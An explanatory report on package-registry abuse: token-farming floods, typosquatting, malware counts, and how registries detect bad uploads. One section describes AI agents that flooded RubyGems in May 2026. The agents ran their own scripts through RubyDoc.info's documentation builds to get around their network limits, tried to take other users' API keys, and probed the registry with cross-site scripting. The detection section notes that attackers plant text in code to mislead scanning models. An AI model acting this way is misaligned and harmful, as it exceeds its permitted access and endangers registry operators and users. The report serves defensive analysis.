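At least some people had seen the packages before they made headlines in November. In a paper presented about four weeks earlier, in mid-October, Wyss and colleagues reproduced part of a publishing script from a package called beneficial_cougar_z3n, which they had found in their March 2025 copy of npm. The excerpt matches the code that Polkovnychenko published in November, down to a variable named randomFruit. Socket says it had been tracking this spam for nearly two years. Sonatype's *Unprecedented Automation* reports that the company's systems flagged a nearly identical package on 10 September, which Sonatype took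 for an early rehearsal. Given the dates, it was more likely a late addition to the spam. npm removed the packages only after several companies had publicised them in the same week.

### What the farmers earned

Flooding a registry can be profitable even when each package earns very little on average. Suppose a campaign costs F to set up, each upload costs c, and each package has probability p of earning v. Then n packages earn n(pv − c) − F on average. Registries charge nothing, so c is close to zero, and almost any positive pv is enough to make a large campaign profitable. If a hundred packages don't cover the cost of writing the script and opening accounts, a hundred thousand might. A password thief can profit even if p is tiny because v is large. With Tea, v was small but p was close to 1, because almost every package helped to raise a farmer's reward.

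The reward was very small. During the trial, tokens had no value, and users collected points that tea planned to make redeemable later. *What happened to tea* (2026) describes the launch of the real token on 4 June 2026. Its price fell by 75% in the first hour and kept falling until all 100 billion tokens together were worth about $7 million. If the spammers had received one token in every thousand, their share would have been worth $7,000. That is $1.29 for each account and about three cents for each of the 207,101 packages, which is still more than an upload costs.

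McCarty says the scheme made money, and cites as proof a file in one of the IndonesianFoods packages that records TEA earnings. But he wrote in November 2025, seven months before the token's launch, so those earnings were probably only a claim on money that might come later. The hope of being paid was enough to fill npm with hundreds of thousands of packages, and Phylum had asked in 2024 what people would do for tokens that were worth something.

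Token farming burdens the registry and everyone who scans it, rather than the farmers. According to AWS, the non-functional packages take up storage and bandwidth and clutter search results. Tea's designers could end the incentive by changing the reward rules, but npm could only clean up the packages.

### Links, lookalikes and reserved names

Registries give every package a public page that search engines can index, so they are a cheap place to advertise. Sonatype counts packages that try to get clicks on spam links as a common form of registry abuse. A developer known as One Dionys gave a rare first-hand account of trying to climb search rankings. In April 2024, Sonatype noticed that he had published 13,995 npm packages from several accounts, each depending on other packages of his. He told the company that he had wondered whether a package with many dependencies would "rank number one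 in search engines". He copied other people's useful packages, republished them for a few days, saw no effect on his ranking and stopped. He also said that he had earned nothing from tea, but every package contained a tea.yaml file, so search rankings were probably not his only aim.

Typosquatters need only one person to install the package. The best-documented mass producer of lookalike names is the Lazarus Group, a hacking group that works for the North Korean government. Sonatype attributed more than 800 packages to it in 2025, 97% of them on npm. Few relied on plain misspellings. About 43% included the name of a popular tool, such as Tailwind, Vite or React, so that they looked like the small add-ons that web developers install without much thought. Sonatype traced 341 of the packages to 32 templates, which suggests that the group generated them by script. Almost all contained a dropper,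 a small program that fetches the real malware later, and about 64% contained code for stealing secrets.

This was barely a flood, at little more than two packages a day, and it made money differently from the tea campaigns. A developer's computer often holds API keys for a company's systems, so a single installation can make up for all the failures. Removing a package doesn't hurt the group much, since the group can publish another variant from the same template.

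Squatting on a package name requires no victim and hardly any code. *The Namespace Locusts* (2026), a Ruby developer's polemic against careless publishing, describes a user of crates.io, the registry for the language Rust, who created 104 packages just to reserve their names. When a protocol called ACP appeared, people claimed the gem names acp, acp_ruby and acp_client_rb, so Dewayne VanHoozer, who had a working implementation, had to name his gem simple_acp. The polemic's author has a stake in this because someone copied his gem and tried to publish the copy under the same name, but the gem names are easy to check. The squatter gains a name that may become valuable or that someone may install by guessing, including names that AI models invent. Such a package has to stay up for years to be worth anything, and it often does because an empty package contains nothing for a malware scanner to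 find.

### What counts as a malicious package?

Sonatype publishes most of the best-known statistics on malicious packages, and these campaigns make up a large part of its counts. It logged 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025. Its report breaks them down by type of threat, which gives these approximate numbers.

| Type of threat | Share | Packages |
|---|---|---|
| Repository abuse, such as farming TEA tokens or spam links | 55.9% | 254,100 |
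| Potentially unwanted applications, such as empty packages and demos | 27.5% | 125,000 |
| Theft of information about the computer | 5.7% | 25,900 |
| Theft of secrets, such as keys and passwords | 3.9% | 17,700 |
| Droppers | 2.7% | 12,300 |
| Backdoors, which give an intruder lasting access | 2.1% | 9,500 |
| Deliberately unreadable code | 1.6% | 7,300 |
| Corruption of data | 0.6% | 2,800 |

The first two types account for about 379,200 packages, leaving some 75,500 that might steal from or harm whoever installs them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* (2026) rounds the two shares to 56% and 28%, which would leave about 72,700. Either way, only about one in six packages in the headline figure is malicious in the sense most readers would assume. The remainder is an estimate because the subtraction assumes that each package has one label.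 The shares do add up to 100%, which fits that assumption, but Sonatype gives most Lazarus packages several labels.

One campaign, IndonesianFoods, supplied 169,538 of the packages, more than a third of the year's total. Sonatype's report states that the campaign created more than 150,000 of them in "a couple of days", but evidence from Endor Labs and Snyk suggests that many were much older. An annual count like this groups packages by when researchers found them, which may be long after their authors published them.

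That makes trends hard to interpret. Sonatype (2026) announced the report with the headline that open-source malware had grown by 75%. In the report, the company's running count rose 58% during 2025, from about 778,600 to 1,233,219, so the headline must use a different baseline. Without IndonesianFoods, the rise would have been about 37%.

The swings in 2026 were even larger. Sonatype's first-quarter figure of 21,764 was less than a fifth of the quarterly average for 2025. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* (2026) then put the running total at 1.8 million at the end of June. That implies about 545,000 new packages in three months, more than in the whole of 2025. The company mentions large repository-abuse campaigns in that quarter. The 25-fold rise in new packages from the first quarter to the second does not mean that installing a package became 25 times as dangerous.

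Others define malicious packages differently. McCarty wrote that his 86,583 packages more than doubled the known number of malicious packages on npm. Sonatype's running total across several registries was already approaching 780,000 at the start of that year, so the two must have been counting different things.

A larger total makes the filter that Sonatype sells look more necessary. Crowdfund Insider's *Sonatype IDs 21,764 Open Source Malware Packages in Q1* (2026) repeats the company's claim that the filter prevented 136,107 attacks that quarter. In 2024 Sonatype called One Dionys's packages a "virtually benign flood" and classed them as potentially unwanted, but by late 2025 it was describing similar packages as malware. AWS, which also sells a scanner, put "malicious" in its title but explained that the packages contained no overtly malicious code.

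The broad label is practical because companies want to keep junk packages out of their software, whatever the uploader intended. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, gave the IndonesianFoods packages the identifiers it uses for malicious packages so that tools could block them automatically. Sonatype also publishes the breakdown in its report. But the 75,500 figure is a better starting point for estimating how many packages are designed to steal passwords, and the smaller categories within it are better still.

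### Why the RubyGems flood looked so strange

None of these motives fits what OpenAI's agents did. They earned no tokens, few people downloaded their packages, and they apparently stole no keys. Every earlier large flood could at least plausibly have brought someone money or attention, so Socket's analysts understandably couldn't settle on a motive in May.

The agents' flood was also far easier to notice. *The Namespace Locusts* puts the growth of RubyGems at about 17,000 gems in three years, or 16 a day, while the agents submitted about 1,000 a day, some 60 times as many. The tea flood at its peak brought npm roughly 30 times its usual number of new packages, but the IndonesianFoods packages were spread over a long period in a registry that gained about 750,000 packages in 2025. They also did not target npm's website, whereas some of the agents' packages probed RubyGems itself for security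 flaws, which was bound to get its security team's attention.

Like the spammers, the agents could upload for free, so it made sense to keep trying names and methods even if most failed. But the agents needed their packages for much less time. A tea farmer loses dependents whenever npm deletes packages, so a thorough clean-up cuts the reward. An agent that uses a gem to carry a web page needs the gem only until something downloads it, perhaps a few minutes later. Any packages that worked had already served their purpose by the time RubyGems yanked them.

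## How can an upload do harm if nobody installs it?

Hardly anyone downloaded the packages from the May 2026 flood, yet the agents got their code to run on other people's servers. By the time a user installs a new gem, the registry has unpacked it and read its metadata, mirrors have copied it, security scanners have examined it, and a website may have built documentation from it. Staff may also have opened its page in a browser. Each of these steps handles material from a stranger, so an attacker who finds a weakness in any of them can do harm just by uploading a package.

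### The documentation site that ran the agents' code

The website RubyDoc.info hosts documentation for gems. Anyone who publishes a gem can request documentation for it, and the site's servers then download and process the gem, as Xakep explains. Most of this work is just reading the source code. A program called YARD collects the comments in which programmers explain what each part does and turns them into web pages.

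However, a gem can also contain a settings file for the documentation build, and The Hacker News quotes the researchers as saying that this file can link to Ruby scripts. Projects can use these scripts to customize the layout of their documentation, but the build runs any script it loads. The agents published gems whose settings pointed to their own scripts and then requested documentation, so RubyDoc.info's servers ran the agents' code. This is called remote code execution, and it normally requires a software flaw, but here the build was working as intended.

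The scripts then fetched the council pages through RubyDoc.info's internet connection and published them on RubyGems as new packages. OpenAI says its agents lacked full internet access, but they could evidently reach the registry, and RubyDoc.info gave them a computer that could reach the rest of the internet.

This explains how the scripts reached the machines where they ran, a question Edwards (2026) left open in May in *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*. Edwards saw that the scripts did not spread by themselves and concluded that something else had placed them there, so he advised companies to search their own computers for traces. Two of the file names he listed refer to YARD, and one of the folder names begins with "rubydoc". In hindsight, these names pointed to the documentation site. He also thought the campaign used several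 API keys so that it could survive losing one, but separate agents with separate accounts would explain the keys equally well.

### Why the container didn't help

RubyDoc.info built documentation inside a container, which separates a program's files and processes from the rest of the machine. This makes it much harder for a hostile script to damage the server or interfere with other people's builds. But if the container has a network connection, a script inside it can still visit websites, and the agents needed little more than that to fetch public pages.

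Cutting off the builder's network access after the gem had arrived would have stopped them. The script would still have run, but it could not have fetched a council calendar or published one. A builder that needs some network access can allow connections only to a short list of addresses, but that list would have to exclude RubyGems' upload service, where the agents delivered their results. The most thorough fix is to ignore scripts that come with a gem, though projects with custom documentation would lose part of it.

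Operators still need to keep secrets off such machines. Xakep reports that the agents also tried to obtain other users' API keys from RubyDoc.info's environment.

The settings file of RDoc, another Ruby documentation program, could also cause code to run. RDoc did not limit the kinds of object the file could create, and an update fixed this mistake (hsbt, 2024, *CVE-2024-27281*). RubyDoc.info's problem is harder to fix with an update alone, because some projects may depend on the feature that the agents abused.

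Security scanners deliberately take a similar risk because they can only watch a package's network traffic by running the package. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2265* (2026) records that an automatic scanner run by the Open Source Security Foundation classed a gem as malicious because it communicated with a suspicious domain. Unlike a documentation builder, such a scanner can't work offline, so it needs a network that records connections and limits where they can go. Malicious packages can also attack companies' internal package stores. According to Kitts and colleagues, agents used gems to exploit Artifactory while hacking OpenAI's infrastructure.

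### The registry has to read every upload

RubyGems' servers have to read a gem's metadata, even though they don't run its code. Gems store this metadata in YAML, a text format that can describe Ruby objects as well as words and numbers. A program that creates any object the file describes can end up running an attacker's code.

According to RubyGems (2026), a security researcher found this weakness in 2017 in the part of the registry that read checksums, where it may have been since 2012. The team fixed it within hours by allowing only certain types of object, but uploads could still use up a server's memory or processing capacity before the registry had checked anything. GitHub Security Lab warned that someone who pushed several such gems could tie up all the processes that handle uploads and stop the whole service.

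Aaron Patterson, a Ruby developer, designed a better solution that first reads the file as a tree of plain text. The registry checks that tree without letting Ruby build objects from it, so a hostile file has far fewer ways to influence the program that reads it.

Even so, RubyGems.org had to fix another critical flaw in November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *One Push Key Was All It Took to Run Code on RubyGems.org* (2026), anyone with an upload key could put a search pattern into a gem's metadata, and the registry would prepare it for use. In local tests, the maintainers combined this with a memory bug in Ruby to run code on the part of the system that handles uploads. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and any new publisher can get an upload key for free.

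The maintainers fixed the flaw on 4 November and disclosed it about three weeks later. They checked 29,100 gems published in the preceding month and found no sign of an attack, but they can't rule out earlier attacks because the registry had not recorded the contents of uploads.

### Code aimed at the staff's browsers

A gem's page on the registry displays text that the uploader wrote, such as a description and author names. The cross-site scripting that Maciej Mensfeld reported during the flood hides code in this text. When a logged-in user views the page, the code runs with that user's permissions. This endangers one account if the user is an ordinary visitor, but it could endanger the whole registry if the user is a staff member who can remove packages and block publishers.

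Risky Bulletin reported that the May packages contained code of this kind, meant to steal data from the systems of RubyGems' developers, though it was unclear what data. A flood makes such an attack more likely to work because staff have to look through hundreds of suspicious packages in a hurry.

The evidence for the cross-site scripting attempt is weaker than for the RubyDoc.info route. It comes from what the registry's security team said in May, and Kitts and colleagues do not list cross-site scripting among their key findings. Neither they nor the security team have reported that the attempt worked.

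Sites usually fix this by converting every character that a browser could mistake for code before displaying it. Many also tell browsers to run scripts only from approved addresses, which limits the damage if the conversion fails somewhere. Staff can inspect suspicious packages in a browser that isn't logged in to anything.

### The API key that could go to the wrong person

On 12 May, while RubyGems was dealing with the flood, attackers used at least six packages to try to exploit a flaw in how the registry handled keys, according to TecnoAndroid's *RubyGems sotto attacco*.

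RubyGems uses a content delivery network called Fastly. Fastly's servers, spread across many places, keep copies of the registry's responses and send them to nearby users, so the registry doesn't have to answer the same request repeatedly. This works well for gems, which are the same for everybody, but it is dangerous for a response meant for one person.

RubyGems' *Security advisory* explains how a caching error exposed users' API keys. When someone signed in with an old version of the gem program, the registry created an API key and sent it back. The program asks for compressed responses by default, and compressing them prevented another part of the software from marking the response as private, so Fastly stored the key for up to an hour. The next person to sign in through the same Fastly location received the first user's key and unknowingly acted as that user from then on. Fastly could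 also send the key to someone who had not signed in.

Marshall, in *Securing the Supply Chain*, describes testing this with two accounts that had different email addresses and passwords. Both received the same key.

Each of these "legacy" keys worked for every gem its owner had and never expired. A thief could have used one to publish a new version of a popular gem, withdraw old versions or add another owner. Nobody could have altered versions that were already public, and multi-factor login would have blocked the thief if the owner had turned it on for API requests.

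The software change behind the flaw dates from October 2016. RubyGems can't tell when Fastly began storing the responses, so it assumes the flaw was open for most of the roughly nine years since then. Every version of the gem program was affected for the first four years. Versions released since December 2020 sign in by a different method, and Marshall concludes that this limited the exposure, because no supported version still used the old method. But in July 2026, 18% of sign-ins through the gem program still came from affected versions, one of which Apple ships with macOS.

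Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ruby ecosystem's central package repository* (2024) reports 33 issues found in five engineer-weeks, but the cache flaw remained for almost two more years. It was easy to miss because a plain test request does not ask for compression, so the response looked correct.

Marshall, who works for Truffle Security, reported the flaw on 6 July 2026. RubyGems fixed it on 9 July by clearing the stored copies and instructing caches never to store these responses and to keep responses to different users apart. On 23 July it revoked every legacy key, notified the users who had held one and published its account of the flaw. A key stolen in May would no longer work, but any owner a thief had added to a gem would remain, so RubyGems asked publishers to check their gems.

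### Did the agents get anyone's key?

RubyGems says it found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw to steal keys. Kitts and colleagues, as quoted by TechRadar, confirmed with the registry that the agents' approach could have worked, but only if somebody with an old version of the gem program signed in within an hour of the attempt, through the same Fastly location. If each of the six packages tried once, together they covered at most six hours of sign-ins.

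The registry's logs are poor evidence either way. They cover only a recent period, and the advisory does not say whether that period reached back to 12 May, eight weeks before Marshall's report. They also record everything done with a stolen key under its owner's name. Only the network address and the description of the program that made the request might differ, and RubyGems had no alerts for keys used from a new address. During their first review in July, staff also didn't know that agents had tried the flaw in May, because the researchers didn't publish this until September.

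The lack of reported damage is somewhat better evidence against theft. A thief who published with a stolen key would have left an unexpected version of a gem, which its owner might have noticed, and no user had reported one when the advisory came out. Agents could also open their own accounts and get keys, so they didn't need stolen ones to store council pages. Theft in May is therefore unlikely, but an agent could have obtained a key and never used it, and the logs would probably not show that.

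### Packages as storage

The agents' scripts on RubyDoc.info could fetch pages, but files in a temporary build environment normally disappear when the build ends. Publishing the pages as gems preserved them. Xakep mentions permanent storage as one theory of why the agents chose such a roundabout method, and getting around request limits as another. The two theories are compatible with each other and with OpenAI's explanation.

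Edwards points out that such uploads are difficult to spot for a company trying to stop data leaving its network. They travel over an encrypted connection to an address that programmers use every day, and the contents are compressed, so a filter that looks for sensitive words finds none. Kitts and colleagues report that the agents also tried to store data in RubyGems' webhooks, the notices that the registry sends to other services when someone publishes a gem.

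Council agendas were already public, so the agents' storage harmed the registry more than the councils. A case from June 2026 suggests that storing private data could do much more harm. Mend.io's *RubyGems supply chain attack* describes 14 gems, uploaded within six and a half hours, that held the contents of a password vault, including passwords, credit card numbers, cloud service keys and cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases. A malicious browser extension had collected the data, packed it into gems inside the browser and uploaded them.

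The target in this case was a mock password manager filled with invented data, as Mend's post explains, so nobody lost real passwords. The post's introduction, however, presents it as the theft of a complete vault from 1Password, a popular password manager. Mend can't tell whether the uploader was a researcher or someone rehearsing a theft, but it found that the tool worked. Whether the target was real matters for counting victims, but makes little difference to a registry deciding how to respond.

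Mend calls the registry a dead drop, a place where one person leaves something for another to collect. A thief who uses a registry this way doesn't need their own server, which the police could seize or a company could block. But a public registry also exposes the stolen data. Mend could read these gems and use their timestamps to reconstruct the order of events, and anyone else who found them could have read the passwords too. A thief could keep the contents private by encrypting the data first. If the data had been real and unencrypted, the victim would have had to assume that strangers had copies, even after the gems were yanked.

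### What junk costs everyone else

Even packages that attack nothing take up time and computing power. The 29,100 gems that staff checked after the November flaw work out to about 950 uploads a day, which must include new versions of existing gems. If October was a typical month, the agents' uploads in May roughly doubled the normal number.

Disk space was probably the smallest problem, because web pages compress well. The notices were a bigger one. Several hundred services received a notice for each new gem, so 2,000 uploads could have produced several hundred thousand notices. Edwards reports that RubyGems slowed down its webhooks during the flood. People also had to decide what to remove, and Mensfeld wrote on 12 May that the team had been working on the attack for hours.

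The gems probably had little effect on users' searches. Someone looking for a gem to read spreadsheets is unlikely to come across one named with "oai" and seven digits. The tea spam on npm was worse for searches because it had far more packages, and they were made to look like ordinary projects.

Junk also fills up the databases that companies use to block dangerous packages. One gem from the researchers' list, agentoaitestabc123, is in the Open Source Security Foundation's database of malicious packages. OffSeq's *Malicious code in agentoaitestabc123 (RubyGems)* repeats the entry without a severity score or detailed technical information, so a security team that gets an alert about this gem learns little except that it is malicious.

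Such entries can arrive in very large batches. OSV's *MAL-2026-8488* (2026) lists a gem with a meaningless name and was published just after noon UTC on 7 July. OSV's *MAL-2026-9740* (2026) lists another and was published less than 13 minutes later, with a number 1,252 higher. If the numbers ran in sequence, the database was gaining about 100 entries a minute. Judging by their names, the gems seem to be left over from a flood, though neither entry identifies which one.

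The maintainers of crates.io, the Rust registry, announced that they would stop writing a blog post about every malicious package, because the vast majority showed no evidence of real use and the posts had become noise (Harvey, 2026, *crates.io*). They still issue a formal security advisory for each one, which people can follow through a feed, and they still write a post if a malicious package has real users.

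## How do registries detect bad uploads, and how well does it work?

A package that steals passwords can pass the format and ownership checks that registries run on every upload. To catch such packages, registries and security companies read the code, run it in isolation, look at who uploaded it and how, compare it with other packages and, increasingly, use language models to analyze it. Every method misses some bad packages and raises false alarms that somebody has to check.

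### Reading the code

The detection method that needs the least computing examines a package's files without running them. GuardDog, a free scanner, applies hand-written rules, for example to flag code that decodes hidden text and then runs it. Other scanners count features of the code, such as commands that open network connections, and feed the counts to a statistical model trained on known good and bad packages. The model scores each package, and the operator sets the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad packages but also flags more harmless ones.

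*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) tested GuardDog, a rule-based scanner, and machine-learning models on 3,190 malicious and 3,368 harmless Python packages. When each tool was allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the harmless packages, GuardDog caught 6.6% of the malicious ones and the best model caught 95.3%.

Attackers can get round such scanners with obfuscation, which makes code harder to read without changing what it does. For example, they can store a web address as a scrambled string that the program unscrambles as it runs. Montaruli and colleagues built a tool that kept disguising each malicious package in new ways to lower the score the model gave it, and the best model's detection rate dropped to 24%. Training the model on disguised samples brought the rate back to 87%, though only against the same set of tricks. Real attackers disguised their code less,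 and only 66 of the 254 malicious packages that the team's detectors found on PyPI in late 2024 used any of these tricks.

Attackers may also be moving their code to places that scanners check less closely. An earlier study found that 69% of malicious Python packages hid their code in the file that runs during installation, compared with 38% in the sample that Montaruli and colleagues examined in 2025.

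### Running it in isolation

A scanner can also run the package in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records which files the code opens and which addresses it contacts. Disguising the code helps an attacker less here, because scrambled code has to unscramble itself before it can do anything.

*PyFEX* (2026) describes a tool that explores the different paths a Python program could take and then has a language model judge the resulting record. A comparison with PyPI's own removals showed that the tool had missed packages that check which account names in a long list exist on Instagram or Amazon's cloud. These packages harm people other than the person running them, so nothing on the test machine looks wrong.

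Malware can also avoid detection by delaying its malicious activity. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 lookalike npm packages that waited 48 to 96 hours before their main round of theft. They skipped the wait on automated build servers, presumably because those machines rarely run that long. A sandbox that stops after a few minutes would miss the delayed theft, but it could still catch these packages because they stole cryptocurrency keys within seconds.

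Sandboxes that only install packages can also miss code that runs later. The gems that attacked RubyDoc.info ran their code when the site built documentation from them, so installing them in a sandbox would probably have revealed nothing unusual.

### Judging the account and the upload

Some warning signs come from outside the code, such as the account's age, the speed of its uploads and a name that resembles a popular package's. In 2025, PyPI began automatically flagging possible typosquats when someone creates a project (PyPI, 2025). Many projects now use trusted publishing, in which a known build system uploads with a credential that lasts minutes. According to GitHub, a sudden switch to another way of publishing is a useful sign of account takeover, and outsiders then take a closer look in case a thief is using a stolen key.

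Monitoring the rate of activity is the best way to notice a flood, because speed is hard to hide. During the May flood, the rate of new sign-ups alone showed that something was wrong at RubyGems, whatever the gems contained. This method works badly against patient attackers, such as those who, Arghire reported, spread a campaign of eight npm packages over three years.

Account takeovers are even harder to detect. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 of them from 2018 to 2026, and in six the attacker controlled the maintainer's whole registry account rather than just a publishing token. An attacker with the whole account can also change its settings, so less of their activity would look out of place. Honest publishers sometimes look suspicious too, for instance when a company splits a large toolkit into many packages and releases them all in one afternoon.

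### Grouping near-identical packages

Floods consist largely of copies. A registry can compare the checksum of each uploaded file with those of known malware, which takes almost no computation but fails as soon as an attacker changes one character. It can also compare uploads more loosely by looking for shared code, web addresses or naming patterns.

Montaruli and colleagues sorted 92 malicious PyPI packages by hand and found 22 campaigns. Packages in the same campaign usually appeared within a few days of each other. Automatic sorting would have helped in the May flood, when many of the agents' packages mentioned the same page-fetching service. But honest developers use that service too, and many legitimate packages start from a shared template, so grouping is safer for deciding which packages one person should review together than for deleting them automatically.

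### Asking a language model

A language model can explain what a piece of code seems to be for, even when the code resembles nothing in a scanner's detection rules. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, tested 13 models and found that the models missed few malicious packages but flagged many harmless ones. In 51% of the combinations of model, prompt and settings, more than half of the flagged packages were harmless.

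The researchers scored the models by combining the share of bad packages caught with the share of alarms that were correct, with 1 as a perfect score. Averages ranged from 0.40 for a small open model to 0.99 for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut the average score from 0.74 to 0.23.

These results come from only 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages, so a single miss lowers the detection rate by ten percentage points. The harmless packages were also short, at 260 lines or fewer, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far better than any in the test. The study is a useful warning about weak models and careless prompts, but its results are a poor guide to what a registry could achieve now. The researchers recommend using the models to choose packages for human review.

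Real packages can be much longer, and a model can take in only so much text at once. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 512 unusually large npm files and found that existing scanning methods analysed only 69 to 86% of them. Attackers take advantage of this limit. In June 2026, malware in ai-sdk-ollama, an npm package with over 100,000 weekly downloads, was stored as a list of 1.3 million numbers that the program turned back into code when it ran. The 4.5-megabyte file was too big for many models.

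CASHEWS shrinks such files before a model scans them. It decodes hidden code, drops parts that can't affect sensitive operations such as sending data out, and shortens long names and strings. Shortening also gives attackers less room to plant text meant to make the model classify the code as safe. After shrinking, the scanners analysed at least 98.8% of the files, the share of malicious files they missed fell by up to 18.6 percentage points, and they cost about a third less. The researchers all work for Socket, which sells a scanner, and they tested only the largest tenth of their files, where shrinking helps most.

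### Results on live uploads

Detectors do worse on live uploads than on laboratory collections. The model that caught 95% of malicious packages in the laboratory caught 69% on PyPI. After Montaruli and colleagues retrained it on real uploads, it caught 83% in a later test. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a live test in which the developers of a scanner ran it on every package uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks. *MOLOT System Card* (2026) describes a two-month live test in which a company scanned packages its own developers had asked to use.

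| Test | Packages scanned | Bad packages caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montaruli and colleagues, 1% setting | 91,949 PyPI releases over 37 days in spring 2025 | 180 of 216 (83%) | 781, or 21 a day |
| Montaruli and colleagues, 0.1% setting | The same releases | 92 of 216 (43%) | 81, or 2 a day |
| *MalGuard* | 64,348 PyPI packages in December 2024 and January 2025 | 113, out of an unknown total | 31, or fewer than 1 a day |
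| *PyFEX* | PyPI uploads over 90 days from August 2025 | 212, out of an unknown total | 10, or 1 every nine days |
| *MOLOT System Card* | 2,672 npm and PyPI packages over two months | None | About 247, or 4 a day |

*MalGuard* and *PyFEX* may look better than they are because the two totals are unknown. Their developers mainly checked the packages that the scanners had flagged, so the scanners may have kept false alarms low by missing many malicious packages. Even the count of 216 malicious packages in the study by Montaruli and colleagues is a minimum, because it includes only those that somebody had found.

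MOLOT wrongly flagged 9% of the packages it scanned, or four a day. A company with its own security staff can handle that many, but at npm, which receives over 30,000 packages a day by GitHub's count, the same rate would produce nearly 2,800 false alarms a day. Speed is a smaller problem, because MOLOT takes 80 seconds per package and about 28 copies running in parallel could keep up with npm.

Some false alarms also depend on how "malicious" is defined. Of MalGuard's 31 false alarms, 25 were test uploads that used suspicious commands harmlessly. The other six were pranks, including a package called crazy-thursday that only displays "Crazy Thursday" messages.

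### Why a 1% error rate is too high

PyPI began a trial of malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it produced too many false alarms. Vu and colleagues (2023) interviewed PyPI's maintainers about the trial. According to Montaruli and colleagues' summary of those interviews, the maintainers had about 20 minutes a week to review alarms, and each alarm took about a minute.

When bad uploads are rare, even an accurate scanner can produce many false alarms to check. Suppose a registry receives 10,000 uploads a day, of which 100 are bad, and its scanner catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces 95 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about half the alarms are false. If b is the share of uploads that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

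At three minutes per alarm, the 194 alarms take just under 10 hours to review. If a flood adds 2,000 junk packages and the scanner flags 95% of those too, the extra 1,900 alarms bring the day's review to about 105 hours, or 13 people working a full day. At the one minute per alarm that PyPI's maintainers reported, the review would still take about 35 hours.

Grouping near-identical packages would remove most of this review time. If software sorted the 1,900 alarms into, say, 20 groups and a reviewer opened three packages from each, the review would take under 13 hours.

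A scanner built to find malware may not flag junk packages. In that case, the flood adds only about 20 alarms and almost all of the junk stays up. This is roughly what happened on npm with the IndonesianFoods packages.

The example's 1% share of bad uploads is plausible for npm, where GitHub counts hundreds of malicious packages a day. The share on PyPI was lower in the 37-day test, at about one release in 425. With the detector at its 1% setting, only 19% of the alarms were true. At the 0.1% setting, just over half were true, but the detector missed 57% of the bad packages. Montaruli and colleagues calculate that the false alarms at this setting would take 15 minutes a week to check, which is within the time maintainers have for it. But reviewers don't know in advance which alarms are false, so they would have to check all of them, which would take about 33 minutes a week.

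### What RubyGems and PyPI do

RubyGems says its own systems find 70 to 80% of the gems it ultimately removes (Haught, *Update on Malicious Gems Removal*). Outsiders and users report the rest. This isn't a detection rate in the sense of the studies above, because it excludes malicious gems that nobody has found. The true rate must be lower unless RubyGems eventually removes every bad gem.

Public records can also credit the wrong person for a removal. Based on a message on RubyGems' website, Socket reported in August 2025 that the attackers behind 60 malicious gems had withdrawn them. Gooding (2025) corrected this for Socket. RubyGems' security team had removed the gems, and Mend.io had also detected some of them.

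PyPI relies heavily on outside researchers who scan new uploads and report what they find. It received more than 2,800 malware reports between the 2025 and 2026 editions of PyCon US, a Python conference (Larson, *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, 2026). Until August 2024, administrators could do little about a reported project except delete it, which is very hard to reverse. Now they can quarantine it, which hides it from installers and prevents its owner from changing it until an administrator restores or deletes it (PyPI, *Project Quarantine*, 2024). In the first few months, administrators quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one, whose owner had removed obfuscated code that broke PyPI's rules.

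A mistaken quarantine does less damage than a mistaken deletion, so PyPI can quarantine a project on weaker evidence than it would need to delete it. It has since automated quarantine for projects flagged by enough trusted reporters. One version of the plan required reports from two vetted researchers, or from one researcher and one ordinary user, so that nobody could shut down a rival's project alone. As PyPI first built it, quarantine applied to whole projects, so one bad release of an established package would also block the good ones.

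During 2025, PyPI handled 66% of malware reports within 4 hours and 92% within 24 hours. The slowest took four days. This is fast for a small team, but the figures cover only the time after somebody reports a problem. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the full timeline for two account takeovers:

| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| litellm | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
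| telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

The automatic quarantine of telnyx took longer than the response to litellm, probably because the system had to wait for enough reports. The system is most useful at night and at weekends, when staff may not be there to act. Users downloaded the bad versions of litellm more than 119,000 times before the quarantine, so even a quick response to a popular package can come too late for many people.

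### npm's check before publication

npm now tries to close that window by scanning first. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), published on 28 July, announced that an automatic scan would examine every new package before anyone could install it. The scan leads to one of three results: npm publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. The wait is typically about five minutes, and 15 or more at busy times or for large packages. Publishers of blocked packages may receive a notice with an option to appeal, and GitHub may also act against their accounts.

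Security tools are hard to screen because they can look like malware. A program for testing passwords, for example, does much the same thing whether a company or a thief runs it. npm (2026) therefore requires developers of such tools to declare them in the package's metadata, include a file explaining their legitimate use, and publish with two-factor authentication. GitHub's announcement also lists trusted publishing as a permitted method, but npm's policy allows it only in combination with staged publishing, so a developer who relied on the announcement alone could have a release rejected.

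OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* supports scanning before release because it can stop malware before anyone installs it. But it notes that npm was already scanning every version by April, with a person confirming each detection before npm acted. In its view, the announced change was to run this existing scanner, which had let through Shai-Hulud and IndonesianFoods, before release. GitHub has published neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the scanner has improved.

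OpenSourceMalware also argues that nobody could review hundreds of detections a day in five minutes each, so npm must now be blocking packages automatically. Under GitHub's three outcomes, npm could be blocking clear cases automatically and sending doubtful ones to human reviewers. It is still unknown how long held packages wait.

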